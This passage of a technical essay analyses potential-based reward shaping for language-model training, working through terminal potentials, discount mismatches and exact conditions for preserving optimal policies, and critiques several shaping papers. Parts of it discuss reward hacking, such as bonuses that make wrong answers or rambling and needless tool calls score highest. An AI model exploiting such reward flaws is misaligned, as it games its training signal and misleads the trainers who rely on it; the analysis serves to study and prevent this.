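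Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, make this objection for agents that must find a distant goal. They first solve a simplified version of the task, such as a map that shows only rooms, and use each room's value as its potential in the detailed version. If the terminal potentials are zero, all runs that miss the goal have the same return, even one that stops right beside it, so the agent can't use the return to tell which run came closer. They prefer to leave the terminal potentials as they are, so that a run ending in a high-value room scores higher, and to accept that the best policy for the shaped reward may differ from the one they want.

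They then recover the right policy by training two learners on the same experience. One learns from the shaped reward and chooses the actions. The other learns only from the original reward, and its policy is the one they keep. They prove that the second learner converges to an optimal policy, provided that the algorithm can learn about one policy from actions chosen by another and that the first learner keeps trying every action with some probability. The proof doesn't depend on the potential form, because the second learner never receives the bonus. Someone who trains only one learner, on the shaped reward, gains speed but loses this guarantee.

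Grześ finds a related difficulty in R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of its environment and repeatedly computes the best plan from it. R-max treats unexplored states as very valuable places where a plan may end. Grześ shows that if these states have zero potential, even an excellent potential function has no effect on where the agent explores, because R-max solves its model exactly and the bonuses cancel. He therefore allows non-negative potentials in unexplored states and requires zero only at true terminal states. The resulting bias is temporary, because an unexplored state stops being an end once the agent has explored it.

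The complaint about indistinguishable endings is correct, but it is hard to see how to fix it. Two wrong answers with the same outcome reward are equally good by the trainer's measure. A bonus that ranks one above the other in total return changes that measure, even if only among answers that were never going to be optimal. A trainer who values near misses can give them explicit partial credit in the outcome reward and decide how much they are worth relative to a correct answer.

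### Two arguments from form to safety

The next two arguments both go from the potential form to the conclusion that the optimal policy does not change. In each, whether the conclusion follows depends on a term left over after the rest of the sum cancels.

In Rafailov and colleagues' Definition 1, two token rewards are equivalent if they differ by a potential-based reward. On its own, this definition makes any two token rewards r and r′ equivalent, because their difference is a step reward, and every step reward on a prefix tree is potential-based. Suppose r gives 1 for the last line of the correct answers A1 and C1, and r′ gives 1 for the last line of the wrong answers A2 and D1. A potential of −1 at A1 and C1, 1 at A2 and D1, and 0 everywhere else turns r into r′, yet the two rewards share no optimal policy.

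The paper's Theorem 1 adds the missing condition that V* is zero at all terminal states. V* is the value of the best continuation, and the paper uses it as the potential. When the potential is zero at every terminal state, the totals of two equivalent rewards can differ only by −Φ(x), a constant for each prompt, so r and r′ no longer count as equivalent.

The theorem needs this condition because it covers human preferences as well as optimal policies. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their summed rewards. Adding the same constant to both sums leaves that probability unchanged, but adding arbitrary terminal potentials can change it. The probability that a person prefers A1 to A2 is e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, under r and about 0.27 under r′.

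Zero is also a natural terminal potential in that setting. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to all the scores after a given prefix changes no probability, and the authors identify the potential with this free number. After the answer ends, there is no next token and so no score to shift. Their results are therefore sound, but quoting the definition without the theorem is risky.

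The other argument did fail. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to let an expert reward any action directly while keeping the guarantee of the 1999 theorem. Experts find potentials awkward. For example, if the potential is 1 for a recommended action and 0 for everything else, an agent that follows the recommendation and moves on receives 0 − 1 = −1. So they had the agent learn a suitable potential as it went along. A second value function, Φ, learns from the negative of the expert's reward, and the agent receives the difference between successive values of Φ. Once Φ has settled, that difference equals the expert's reward on average.

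The paper adds up the differences from the start of an episode and finds that only the initial value, Φ₀, remains. It concludes that the advice cannot change the optimal policy if Φ starts at zero everywhere. In its test, an agent crossed a 20 × 20 grid with a bonus for moving right or down, towards the goal. When the agent received the bonus directly, it learned to collect the bonus in a loop instead of heading for the goal. With the learned potential, it reached the goal and learned faster than an agent without advice.

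The two claims are inconsistent. A reward that equals the expert's on average has the same optimal policies as the expert's reward. If such a reward could never change the optimal policy, no reward could, but the added reward kept the bicycle from going straight to its goal.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. An agent chooses an action at every step, so the differences must be summed from the current step onwards, which leaves the current potential of the chosen action, Φₜ(s, a). Using the initial potential instead is correct only for the first action of an episode. The corresponding term in the 1999 theorem is harmless because it depends only on the state, but in this method it differs between actions. Since Φ is learned from the negative of the advice, subtracting it adds the value of all the advice still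 to come, and the agent prefers whatever the expert recommends.

Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested only helpful advice, which could not reveal the flaw. Behboudian and colleagues used a 2 × 2 grid in which the expert rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method did not converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help. When the agent added Φₜ back before choosing each action, it found the optimal policy. But with good advice, this corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. The positive advice had pushed the latest values of Φ further down, so the correction discouraged the recommended moves.

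This error concerns the start of the remaining sum rather than its end. On a prefix tree with potentials on prefixes, the term at the start is −Φ(h), which is the same for every next token, so only the term at the end can change the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues note in passing that their method also leaves a term at the end of a finite episode, which the designer has to remove, for example by setting the terminal potential to zero.

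Their own proposal, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the value of the advice separately, adds it to the ordinary value of each action when choosing, and reduces its weight to zero during training. Because the advice is eventually removed, the best policy is protected whatever the advice is. How well the method works depends on how fast the advice is removed. In the 2 × 2 grid, they removed bad advice ten times as fast as good advice, after picking the best setting for each. A designer who does not know whether the expert's advice is good or bad cannot do the same.

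## What discounting changes

With a discount factor below 1, every step reward on a prefix tree still has a potential, but the potential is no longer the running total. Rearranging F(h, a) = γΦ(h + a) − Φ(h) gives

Φ(h + a) = (Φ(h) + F(h, a)) / γ,

and we can again start from Φ(x) = 0 and work outwards. With γ = 0.9 and the grader's scores from the 17 × 6 example, A has a potential of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and A1 has (0.56 + 0.4)/0.9 ≈ 1.06. For an answer y with T steps, the discounted step rewards add up to

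γᵀΦ(y) − Φ(x).

For A1 this is 0.81 × 1.06 ≈ 0.86, the same as 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4. The totals for A2, C1 and D1 are 0.68, 1.72 and 2.53. Once we add the outcome reward, discounted in the same way, the return is 2.526 for C1 and 2.534 for D1, so the wrong answer, D1, still narrowly has the highest return.

Dividing by γ makes a potential grow even when the model receives no reward. On such a step, γΦ(next) = Φ(current), so the potential is multiplied by 1/γ. With γ = 0.9, if the model receives a reward of 0.5 on its first step and nothing on the next 99, the last potential is 0.5/0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 18,800. The factor γᵀ in the total, here 0.9¹⁰⁰, reduces this to 0.5.

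### A finished answer that repeats forever

Discounted theory usually deals with runs that never end. Jenner and colleagues fit terminal states into it by giving each one a loop back to itself. A finished answer y then repeats forever with zero reward, and a potential for the step rewards must also account for the loop:

0 = γΦ(y) − Φ(y) = −(1 − γ)Φ(y).

If γ is below 1, the only solution is Φ(y) = 0. If γ = 1, the equation reduces to 0 = 0, so Φ(y) can be anything.

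With discounting, the loops force all four terminal potentials in the example to zero. As with a shared end state, a potential then exists only if all the answers have the same total, here discounted. The grader's totals differ, so no potential exists. Without discounting, the loops do not restrict the terminal potentials, so the designer must impose the terminal condition explicitly. Statements of the theorem reflect this difference. Klassen's corollary requires a zero potential at the end state only when γ = 1, and *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, exempts moves out of the end state from the formula only then.

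A designer could try to avoid the loop by treating each repetition as a new state. A potential would then exist, but it would grow by a factor of 1/γ at every repetition, so the discounted theorem, which requires bounded potentials, would not apply.

Suppose a designer uses γ = 0.9 and gives a finished answer a potential of 3. If the formula also applies to the loop, each repetition adds a reward of −0.1 × 3 = −0.3, and the discounted sum of these rewards is −3, which exactly cancels the terminal potential. But training software stops at the end-of-sequence token and never adds these rewards, so in practice the designer has to set the terminal potential to zero in the discounted case too.

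The designer also cannot use another constant for all answers, which would be possible without discounting. A common terminal potential C contributes γᵀC, which depends on the length of the answer. With γ = 0.9 and C = −2, A1 returns 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72 and C1 returns 0.81 − 1.458 ≈ −0.65, so C1 now has the higher return because its penalty arrives later.

### The preference for short answers

Discounting changes the task even without a step reward. The model earns the outcome reward for A1 on its second step and for C1 on its third, so at γ = 0.9 the two correct answers are worth 0.9 and 0.81. Without discounting, both are worth 1. A step reward that preserves the optimal policy of the discounted task therefore preserves a preference for the shortest correct answer.

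If the model could produce any answer at will, the preference for shorter answers would never favour a wrong one, because a wrong answer earns 0 at any length. But a real model must choose between methods that succeed with different probabilities. Suppose a quick method takes 100 tokens and is right 80% of the time, while a careful one takes 500 tokens and is right 95% of the time. With γ = 0.999 per token, the quick method is worth about 0.72 and the careful one about 0.58. The careful method is worth more only if γ is above about 0.9996.

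*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi et al., 2025) proves that such a threshold always exists when the model chooses from a finite set of policies. For every γ close enough to 1, the optimal policies have the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful answers on average. The threshold depends on the problem and what the model can do.

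They tested this by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each reasoning token. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 averaged 170 tokens instead of 218, with accuracy unchanged at 91%. On the harder MATH problems, its answers shrank from 491 tokens to 385, and accuracy went from 64.8% to 64.6%. For each model, they chose the discount that gave the shortest answers while matching the undiscounted run's accuracy in training, so the results show that a suitable discount exists. In a separate series of runs, a smaller γ lowered accuracy. Discounting the whole response instead of only the reasoning also lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, partly because the model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

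### Different discounts in the bonus and the return

The potentials cancel only if the step reward and the return use the same discount factor. This condition is easy to break, for example by copying the formula with γ = 0.9 into a training program that adds rewards without discounting. The errors below remain even if every terminal potential is zero. They are calculated using the running totals from the grader's scores as Φ.

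Take the copied formula. Each intermediate potential enters the sum as γΦ(h) on the step into h and as −Φ(h) on the step out of it. Without discounting in the return, these add up to −(1 − γ)Φ(h), so the total bonus is

−(1 − γ) × (sum of the intermediate potentials).

For C1 that is −0.1 × (0.6 + 1.3) = −0.19. The model receives a penalty at every prefix it passes through, and the penalty is larger when the grader rates the prefix highly.

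In the reverse case, the return is discounted but the step reward is the plain difference Φ(next) − Φ(current). The potential of the prefix after t steps now enters with weight γᵗ⁻¹ on the way in and −γᵗ on the way out. What remains is

(1 − γ) × [Φ(h₁) + γΦ(h₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ(hₜ₋₁)], where the last prefix is the one just before the finished answer.

This has the opposite sign when potentials are positive. The model receives the bonuses early and loses the same total on the last step, when discounting has made the loss count for less.

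| Finished answer | Intermediate potentials | Bonus with γ, return without | Bonus without γ, return with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (correct) | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| A2 (wrong) | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| C1 (correct) | 0.6, 1.3 | −0.19 | 0.18 |
| D1 (wrong) | 0.6, 1.3, 2.1 | −0.40 | 0.35 |

With a bonus weight of 1, the fee breaks the tie between the correct answers in favour of A1, which returns 0.95 against 0.81 for C1. With the loan, C1 replaces A1 as the best answer, because C1 returns 0.81 + 0.18 = 0.99 and A1 returns 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. If the bonus weight is above about 4.8, the wrong answer D1 is best, because it holds the largest loan for the longest time.

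The reverse case is a natural mistake, since rewarding each improvement in a score seems harmless. Nasrin (2026) notes it in *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning*, for an agent that edits summaries of the shape of data. The improvements add up to the total improvement only when the return is undiscounted. The remedy is to put the return's discount factor into the potential difference. Reward functions written by language models can have the same fault. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) says that its generated rewards do not enforce the discount correction, so they are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

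### SHAPE: a deliberate mismatch

A trainer who wants shorter answers can use the fee on purpose. Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, divide each answer into segments at points where the model is unsure of the next token. At each boundary they make the model stop reasoning and give a result at once, typically eight times, and use the share of correct results as the potential. Segment k, with a length of Lₖ tokens, then receives

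R + α(γₖΦ(next) − Φ(current)), where γₖ = max(γ_min, 1 − (Lₖ / L_ref)(1 − γ_min)).

L_ref is a reference length that the trainer sets, and γ_min is the lowest discount factor allowed, 0.9 in the main experiments. A segment of half the reference length has γₖ = 0.95. If it raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.75, its bonus before weighting is 0.2125, compared with 0.25 without discounting. A segment of the same length that starts and ends at a potential of 1 earns −0.05, so once the model can answer correctly, further reasoning reduces its reward. The paper calls this deduction a reasoning tax.

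The experiments used α = 0.3 and compared SHAPE with GRPO and MRT. GRPO is a common training algorithm, which here used only the outcome reward. MRT is an earlier method that rewards progress but has no length penalty. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
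| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE had the highest accuracy and the shortest answers for all three models. The tax probably accounts for only part of the reduction in length, since MRT achieved more than half of it without a tax. A run with γₖ fixed at 0.9 is a better test of the length-dependent discount. In that run, the first model's answers to the 2024 AIME problems grew from 6,164 tokens to 6,955. The paper has no run with γₖ fixed at 1, which would have isolated the effect of the whole tax.

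When γ_min was 0.7, accuracy collapsed. Ai and colleagues explain that strong enough discounting makes the bonus for progress negative. For example, a step from 7/8 to 1 earns a positive bonus only if γₖ is above 0.875. They call the collapse mathematically inevitable, but the calculation shows only that some good steps get a negative bonus. A γ_min of 0.8 is also below 0.875, and they report no collapse there.

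The paper correctly says that policy invariance no longer holds, but its explanation is slightly off. It says that a constant γ would preserve the optimal policy and that a variable one changes it. But its total reward adds up the segments without discounting, so a constant γ of 0.9 would also leave a penalty. A variable γ would preserve policy invariance if the return multiplied each later reward by all the γₖ so far, although the reward for a correct answer would then shrink as the response got longer.

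The paper proves a weaker property instead, that every correct answer earns more than every wrong one if α is below 0.5. In the worst case, it argues, a wrong answer earns at most α and a correct one at least 1 − α. But the proof counts the outcome reward once for every segment, so a correct answer in eight segments receives 8 points before bonuses, which easily covers the tax. If we count the outcome reward once and compare answers to the same prompt, with K segments each, correct answers are certain to stay ahead only if

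α × [1 + (K − 1)(1 − γ_min)] < 1.

With γ_min = 0.9, α must be below about 0.59 for the 8 segments used with the smaller models, and below 0.4 for the 16 used with Qwen3-4B. The experiments set α to 0.3, so the claim that correct answers stay ahead holds for them. But 0.5 is not a safe limit in general, since with 100 segments α would have to be below about 0.09.

### A length forecast as a potential

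*Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how much of an answer is still to come. Each token receives a reward of −(1 − γ), so the discounted value when l tokens remain is −(1 − γˡ). With γ = 0.99, this is about −0.63 when 100 tokens remain and −0.10 when 10 remain. When the researchers used these predictions to steer a model towards answers of about 200 tokens on GSM8K, its accuracy was about 63%, compared with 6% when they cut answers off.

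The paper also discusses two uses in training but tests neither. Adding the length penalty to the objective changes the task, because the model then trades quality against length. Using the forecast as a potential leaves the task unchanged if generation is a discounted decision process, the return and the bonus use the same discount factor, the forecasting model stays frozen while the policy trains, and the potential is zero at the end-of-sequence token.

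The requirement of equal discount factors is easy to miss, because training on text often uses no discounting. The potentials here are negative, so the penalty from the copied formula becomes a reward for length. Suppose two answers diverge at the first token and the forecasts are exact from then on. With γ = 0.99 in the bonus and no discounting in the return, an answer of 1,000 tokens collects about 8.6 points more than one of 100 tokens, while a correct result earns only 1 point. The bonus is meant to signal progress towards the end, but it would teach the model to ramble.

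Discounting the return as well removes this error, but a correct result after 1,000 tokens then adds only about 0.00004 to the return. A trainer who cares about accuracy can keep the return undiscounted and use the plain difference Φ(next) − Φ(current), with Φ set to zero at the end. The forecasting model can still use 0.99 internally, since any function of the state can serve as a potential.

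## The exact condition: comparing total bonuses across finished answers

Without discounting, it makes no difference when the model earns its step rewards. Each finished answer y returns R(y) + αB(y), so we can set the potentials aside and compare totals. If a policy writes y with probability p(y), its expected return is

Σ p(y) × [R(y) + αB(y)], summed over the finished answers.

The model can split its probability in any way at each fork of the prefix tree, so every probability distribution p(y) over finished answers comes from some policy. This is enough to prove three results, all for a bonus weight α above zero.

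### Equal totals are safe for every outcome reward

Suppose every finished answer has the same total bonus C. Any policy's probabilities over finished answers add up to 1, so the bonus adds αC to every policy's expected return. The best policies stay the best, and the difference in expected return between any two policies stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, which is useful because training rarely reaches an exact optimum.

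### Unequal totals are unsafe for some outcome reward

Now suppose that two answers have different totals, with B(y₁) larger than B(y₂), so the weighted gap is g = α(B(y₁) − B(y₂)). Suppose also that the outcome reward is g/2 for y₂, 0 for y₁, and a very low number for every other answer. Without the bonus, the only optimal policy is to write y₂. With the bonus, y₁ is ahead by g − g/2 = g/2, so the only optimal policy is to write y₁. The bonus is therefore guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged for every possible outcome reward only if all answers have the same total.

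That outcome reward is artificial, but the result also holds if the outcome reward is always 1 or 0. If y₁ and y₂ are the only correct answers, both are optimal without the bonus, but y₂ has a lower total reward than y₁ with it.

With such a reward, however, a small enough bonus weight prevents a wrong answer from scoring highest. If α times the difference between the largest and smallest totals is below 1, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, whichever answers are correct. In the 17 × 6 example, the totals run from 0.7 to 3.0, so any α below 1/2.3 (about 0.43) is small enough. Long answers can require a much smaller α. If a grader gives up to 1 point per step and answers have up to 100 steps, the totals can differ by nearly 100, so α has to be about 0.01 or less.

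### The condition for one known outcome reward

Usually the designer has a particular outcome reward in mind. Call the answers with the highest R the best answers. The optimal policies are those that write only best answers, in any mixture. The bonus leaves this set of policies unchanged exactly when both of the following hold:

- B is the same for all the best answers.
- For every other answer y, α(B(y) − B(best)) < R(best) − R(y).

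The proof has two cases. If two best answers have different total bonuses, the one with the lower total drops out of the optimal set. If all the best answers have the same total, they all return R(best) + αB(best), and they remain the only optimal answers exactly when every other answer returns less, which is the inequality rearranged. The inequality must be strict because an answer with an equal return would also be optimal.

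A bonus can therefore vary widely among wrong answers without changing the optimal policy. For decision processes in general, Skalse and colleagues characterize all the changes to a reward that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

### Broken ties and wrong winners

In the running example, the best answers, A1 and C1, have total bonuses of 0.9 and 1.9. These totals differ, so the first part of the condition fails for every α above zero. C1 then returns 1 + 1.9α and A1 returns 1 + 0.9α, so A1 is no longer optimal.

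The wrong answer D1 has a total return of 3.0α. This exceeds A1's return when 3.0α > 1 + 0.9α, or when α is above 1/2.1 (about 0.476). It exceeds C1's return when α is above 1/1.1 (about 0.909).

| Bonus weight α | A1 (correct) | A2 (wrong) | C1 (correct) | D1 (wrong) | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A1 and C1 |
| 0.25 | 1.225 | 0.175 | 1.475 | 0.75 | C1 |
| 0.6 | 1.54 | 0.42 | 2.14 | 1.8 | C1 |
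| 1 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 | D1 |

These changes differ in how much harm they do. When the bonus breaks the tie between A1 and C1, the optimal policy still answers correctly every time, and the designer may prefer the solution that the grader scores higher. When D1 has the highest total reward, the optimal policy always answers incorrectly. Both cases count as changes to the optimal policy and as failures of policy invariance.

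Some bonuses avoid both problems because every successful run earns them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* observes that a one-time milestone bonus can't accumulate through repetition but can still change which runs are preferred. Whether it does depends on the task. Suppose an agent needs a key to reach its goal, and gets 1 point for the goal and 0.2 for first picking up the key. Every successful run includes the key and totals 1.2, while a failed run earns at most 0.2, so the optimal set is unchanged. In the running example, a bonus of 0.2 for writing "20 × 6 = 120" would favour C1 over A1, since A1 reaches 102 without that step.

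The table shows only policies that always write the same answer. A model in training mixes answers, and the total reward can rank these mixtures wrongly at a much lower α. At α = 0.1, a policy that always writes A1 returns 1.09. A policy that writes C1 95% of the time and D1 5% of the time returns 0.95 × 1.19 + 0.05 × 0.3 ≈ 1.15, although it is less accurate. Some pair like this exists for every α above zero, because C1 returns more than A1, and a small enough share of wrong answers doesn't cancel the difference.

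*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) bases its central definition on this kind of reversal. It calls a pair of rewards hackable if one policy can score higher than another on one reward but lower on the other. The paper proves that, when all random mixtures of policies are allowed, every pair is hackable apart from trivial exceptions. On a prefix tree, these exceptions include bonuses whose totals are the same for every finished answer and bonuses whose totals rise in proportion to the outcome reward. Most bonuses that preserve the set of optimal policies do not preserve the whole ranking of policies.

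### The converse of the 1999 theorem

The second result resembles the converse half of Ng and colleagues' 1999 theorem, which says that an added reward without the potential form can change the best policy unless one assumes more about the decision process. For text, if each finished answer has its own potential, the converse applies to no step reward, because every step reward has the potential form. If all answers share one end state, it applies to step rewards whose totals differ between answers.

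Even then, the converse concerns a designer who knows nothing about where actions lead. In the original argument, we can choose the transitions as well as the reward, so it could rely on a move from D back to A, which no model can make by adding text. The second result above applies to text because it keeps text's transitions and requires choosing only the outcome reward.

Jenner and colleagues also narrow the gap for decision processes in general. In their setting, the designer knows which moves are possible but not how likely they are. For example, a designer may know that a robot moves one square at a time on a grid, but not where the walls are. The designer wants an added reward that preserves the optimal policies for every original reward and every set of probabilities consistent with this knowledge.

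By their Theorem 3, an added reward does this exactly when all infinite runs from the same state have the same discounted total. Such a reward is also the difference of a bounded potential. The theorem assumes that γ is below 1, that runs never end and that rewards are bounded. The "only if" direction also assumes distinguishing actions, meaning that whenever a state has two possible successors, the agent has two different actions that can lead to them.

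Text meets this last assumption because different tokens lead to different prefixes. Each token also leads to only one prefix, so there are no unknown probabilities, and only the original reward can vary. If finished answers repeat forever with zero reward, each infinite run from the prompt corresponds to one finished answer. Theorem 3 then requires equal discounted totals, which is the second result with a discount factor. The theorem doesn't cover the undiscounted version, but the short proof above is enough for that case because every answer ends.

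Jenner and colleagues also connect the first two results by proving that, if the guarantee must cover every original reward, preserving the set of optimal policies is equivalent to preserving the ranking of all policies. The proof sets the original reward to zero, which makes every policy optimal. Every policy must then remain optimal when the added reward is the only reward, so the added reward must give all policies the same expected return. The two requirements differ only when the designer fixes the outcome reward.

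### Prefixes with no correct continuation

So far, "optimal" has meant optimal from the prompt. A policy that never writes line B can be optimal in this sense no matter what it would do after B. The 1999 theorem is stronger, because its proof uses the Bellman equation to show that the best action stays the same in every state, including those an optimal policy never visits.

Under the stricter standard, the condition must hold in the part of the tree below each prefix. This adds nothing if all the totals are equal, because answers that share a prefix have earned the same bonus up to that point and so must earn the same bonus after it. For a known outcome reward, however, the stricter standard adds requirements at prefixes from which every continuation is wrong.

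Suppose the model could also follow D with the line "120 − 16 = 94", which the grader scores 0.3 instead of 0.9. Both continuations of D are wrong, so they get the same outcome reward, but the bonus makes the one with 104 the only optimal continuation. The bonus therefore changes what is optimal once the model has reached D, but not the best policy from the prompt, which avoids D if α is low enough.

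When the outcome reward is 1 or 0 and at least one correct answer exists, the stricter standard means that all correct answers must have the same total bonus, and that a wrong answer's total may depend on the step that made success impossible but not on anything the model wrote later. The limit on α still applies.

In practice, most unfinished answers can still be made correct. A model that has written "3 × 6 = 16" can notice the mistake and correct it, although the small example has no such branch. Usually, success becomes impossible only when too few tokens remain for a correction. But if the answer key contains a misprint that no answer matches, success is impossible from the start. Every answer then gets 0, so any difference in total bonuses alone determines which answers are optimal.

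### When chance decides part of the transcript

The second result assumes the model can write any finished answer. With tools, this assumption fails because the model can choose a command but not whether the command succeeds. Unequal total bonuses can then leave the best policy unchanged.

Suppose a command works 80% of the time and times out otherwise, and the trainer gives 0.3 for each success. Each call then adds 0.24 on average, which rewards unnecessary calls. If the trainer subtracts 0.24 from the reward for every call, a success earns 0.06 and a timeout earns −0.24, so the average is 0.8 × 0.06 − 0.2 × 0.24 = 0. Transcripts with different numbers of successes and timeouts can still have different totals, but no policy can raise its expected total by making more or fewer calls.

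More generally, a bonus does not affect the ranking of policies if its average is zero given the transcript so far and the chosen action. The expected total is the sum of these averages, so it is zero for every policy. Adding such a bonus to a potential difference also leaves the ranking unchanged, provided the potential is zero at the end. These combinations are the only step rewards that shift every policy's expected return by the same amount.

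The guarantee depends on knowing the odds that the command works. If it actually works 95% of the time, each call adds 0.045 to the total bonus on average, so unnecessary calls are rewarded again. The same happens if the model can improve the odds by writing better commands, because a fixed deduction of 0.24 is too small for those commands. The incentive to write better commands may be useful, but it changes the ranking of policies. Theorem 3 of Jenner and colleagues does not establish that zero-average bonuses are safe in general, because it requires a guarantee that holds for all possible odds.

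### A bonus that only correct answers receive

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* gives its bonus only to correct answers. A language model first compares pairs of correct solutions, looking at whether the reasoning is sound, well organized and free of repetition. The researchers then train a scorer, the Thinking Reward Model, on about 103,000 of these comparisons. During reinforcement learning, an answer receives

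R × (1 − α + αq),

where q is the scorer's rating, converted to a number between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer gets 0 and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1.

We can write this reward as R + αB with B = R × (q − 1). The total bonus B is 0 for a wrong answer and between −1 and 0 for a correct one. The second part of the condition holds for every α below 1, so no wrong answer can be optimal. The bonus term favors a wrong answer over a correct one by less than α, but the wrong answer's R is lower by 1. The first part fails whenever two correct answers have different ratings. For example, if α = 0.2, A1 has q = 0.9 and C1 has q = 0.6, they receive 0.98 and 0.92, and C1 is no longer optimal.

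The paper's Theorem 5.1, which claims that the optimal set is preserved, is therefore correct in only one direction. If a correct answer exists, every policy that is optimal for the new reward is also optimal for correctness alone, but a policy that is optimal for correctness alone may not be optimal for the new reward.

The proof follows that of Ng and colleagues. It subtracts α times the scorer's rating of the current state from the value of each action, and shows that the results satisfy the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. The argument also requires the value of a finished answer to stay at 0, but the subtraction makes it −αq(y).

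The error is visible at the last step. Take γ = 1 and write q(A) for the rating of the unfinished prefix A. Writing A1 from there has a value of 1 under the outcome reward. In the proof, shaping changes this value to 1 − αq(A), but the model actually receives 1 + α(q(A1) − q(A)). The proof omits αq(A1), which depends on the answer the model writes. The theorem in the appendix sets no condition on the end state.

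The potential in the appendix is also flawed because it depends on text that the model has not yet written. It equals the scorer's rating if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. At C, it would be the rating of C if the model goes on to write C1 but 0 if it goes on to write D1, and a function of the state can't have both values. The formal theorem drops the correctness requirement and uses the rating alone, so it applies to a different reward from the one used in training.

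The reward actually used has a valid potential, like any step reward, but the finished answers have unequal potentials. Setting those to zero would restore the guarantee but make the method useless, because the training algorithm receives only one number for the whole answer, and the rating would disappear from that number. The researchers want the rating to count because, as they explain in their second appendix, a reward for correctness alone can't distinguish an efficient proof from a redundant one, while theirs pushes the model towards the efficient one. This aim is sensible but incompatible with leaving the optimal set unchanged.

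The measured gains do not depend on the theorem. The researchers trained three models with correctness alone, with their own scorer, and with ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, an existing process reward model, in the same formula. The table gives average accuracy on five science and general reasoning benchmarks, then on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Correctness alone | With ReasonFlux | With Thinking Reward Model |
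|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3%, 32.5% | 17.5%, 33.3% | 19.4%, 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9%, 44.0% | 30.1%, 44.5% | 31.1%, 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9%, 20.4% | 29.8%, 23.2% | 31.8%, 24.2% |

A perfect policy would be equally accurate under all three rewards. These models are far from perfect, so a reward that distinguishes between correct answers can still help them learn. The scorer is also useful without training the answering model. When it picked the best of 16 answers by Qwen3-8B to each AIME 2024 problem, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 44.7% for a single answer. The evidence that the trained models reason better is weaker, because DeepSeek-V3.2, the language model that judged their reasoning, also produced the comparisons used to train the scorer.

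### A bonus that only wrong answers receive

By contrast, VPPO, the method in *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), gives a bonus to wrong answers that begin well. It uses a process reward model only to find the first mistake. A correct answer earns 1. A wrong answer earns α (0.5 in the experiments) at the end of a rewarded portion that lies before the first mistake. If that portion is empty, or the process reward model finds no mistake, the wrong answer earns nothing.

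In the running example, A2 and D1 begin with correct lines. If the whole correct beginning counts, each earns 0.5, while A1 and C1 earn 1. B is 0 for every correct answer and either 0 or 1 for a wrong one, so the correct answers remain tied and a wrong answer earns at most α. VPPO therefore preserves the optimal set whenever a correct answer exists and α is below 1. The paper allows α to be as high as 1, but at exactly 1 a wrong answer with a correct beginning would earn as much as a correct answer.

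This conclusion doesn't require an accurate process reward model. On 1,700 wrong solutions from ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which the first error is marked, the model found that error 63.2% of the time. It stopped too early in 25.0% of cases and too late in 7.3%, and found no error in 4.5%. Even with these mistakes, a wrong answer can't earn more than 0.5. A wrong answer that looks right at every step earns nothing, although it would do best if the trainer added up step scores.

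The ranking of imperfect policies can still change. Suppose one policy is correct 40% of the time and otherwise goes wrong in the first line, while another is correct 30% of the time and otherwise begins well, earning 0.5 for each wrong answer. The first returns 0.40 and the second returns 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Liu and colleagues would probably welcome this, since they see good beginnings as worth building on. In a random sample of 3,000 wrong answers, 88% contained at least one correct step, and the part before the first mistake averaged 34% of the steps.

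They also tested whether correct beginnings help the model reach a correct answer. On 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct beginning of a failed attempt. The comparison favours the second method, which had 32 attempts from each beginning, or up to 1,024 per problem. For an idealized tree with H layers and few correct paths, they prove that the number of samples needed grows roughly as 2ᴴ/H when learning from outcomes alone, but roughly in proportion to H with their reward. The bonus lets the learner learn the path in parts instead of having to guess nearly all of it before receiving any signal.

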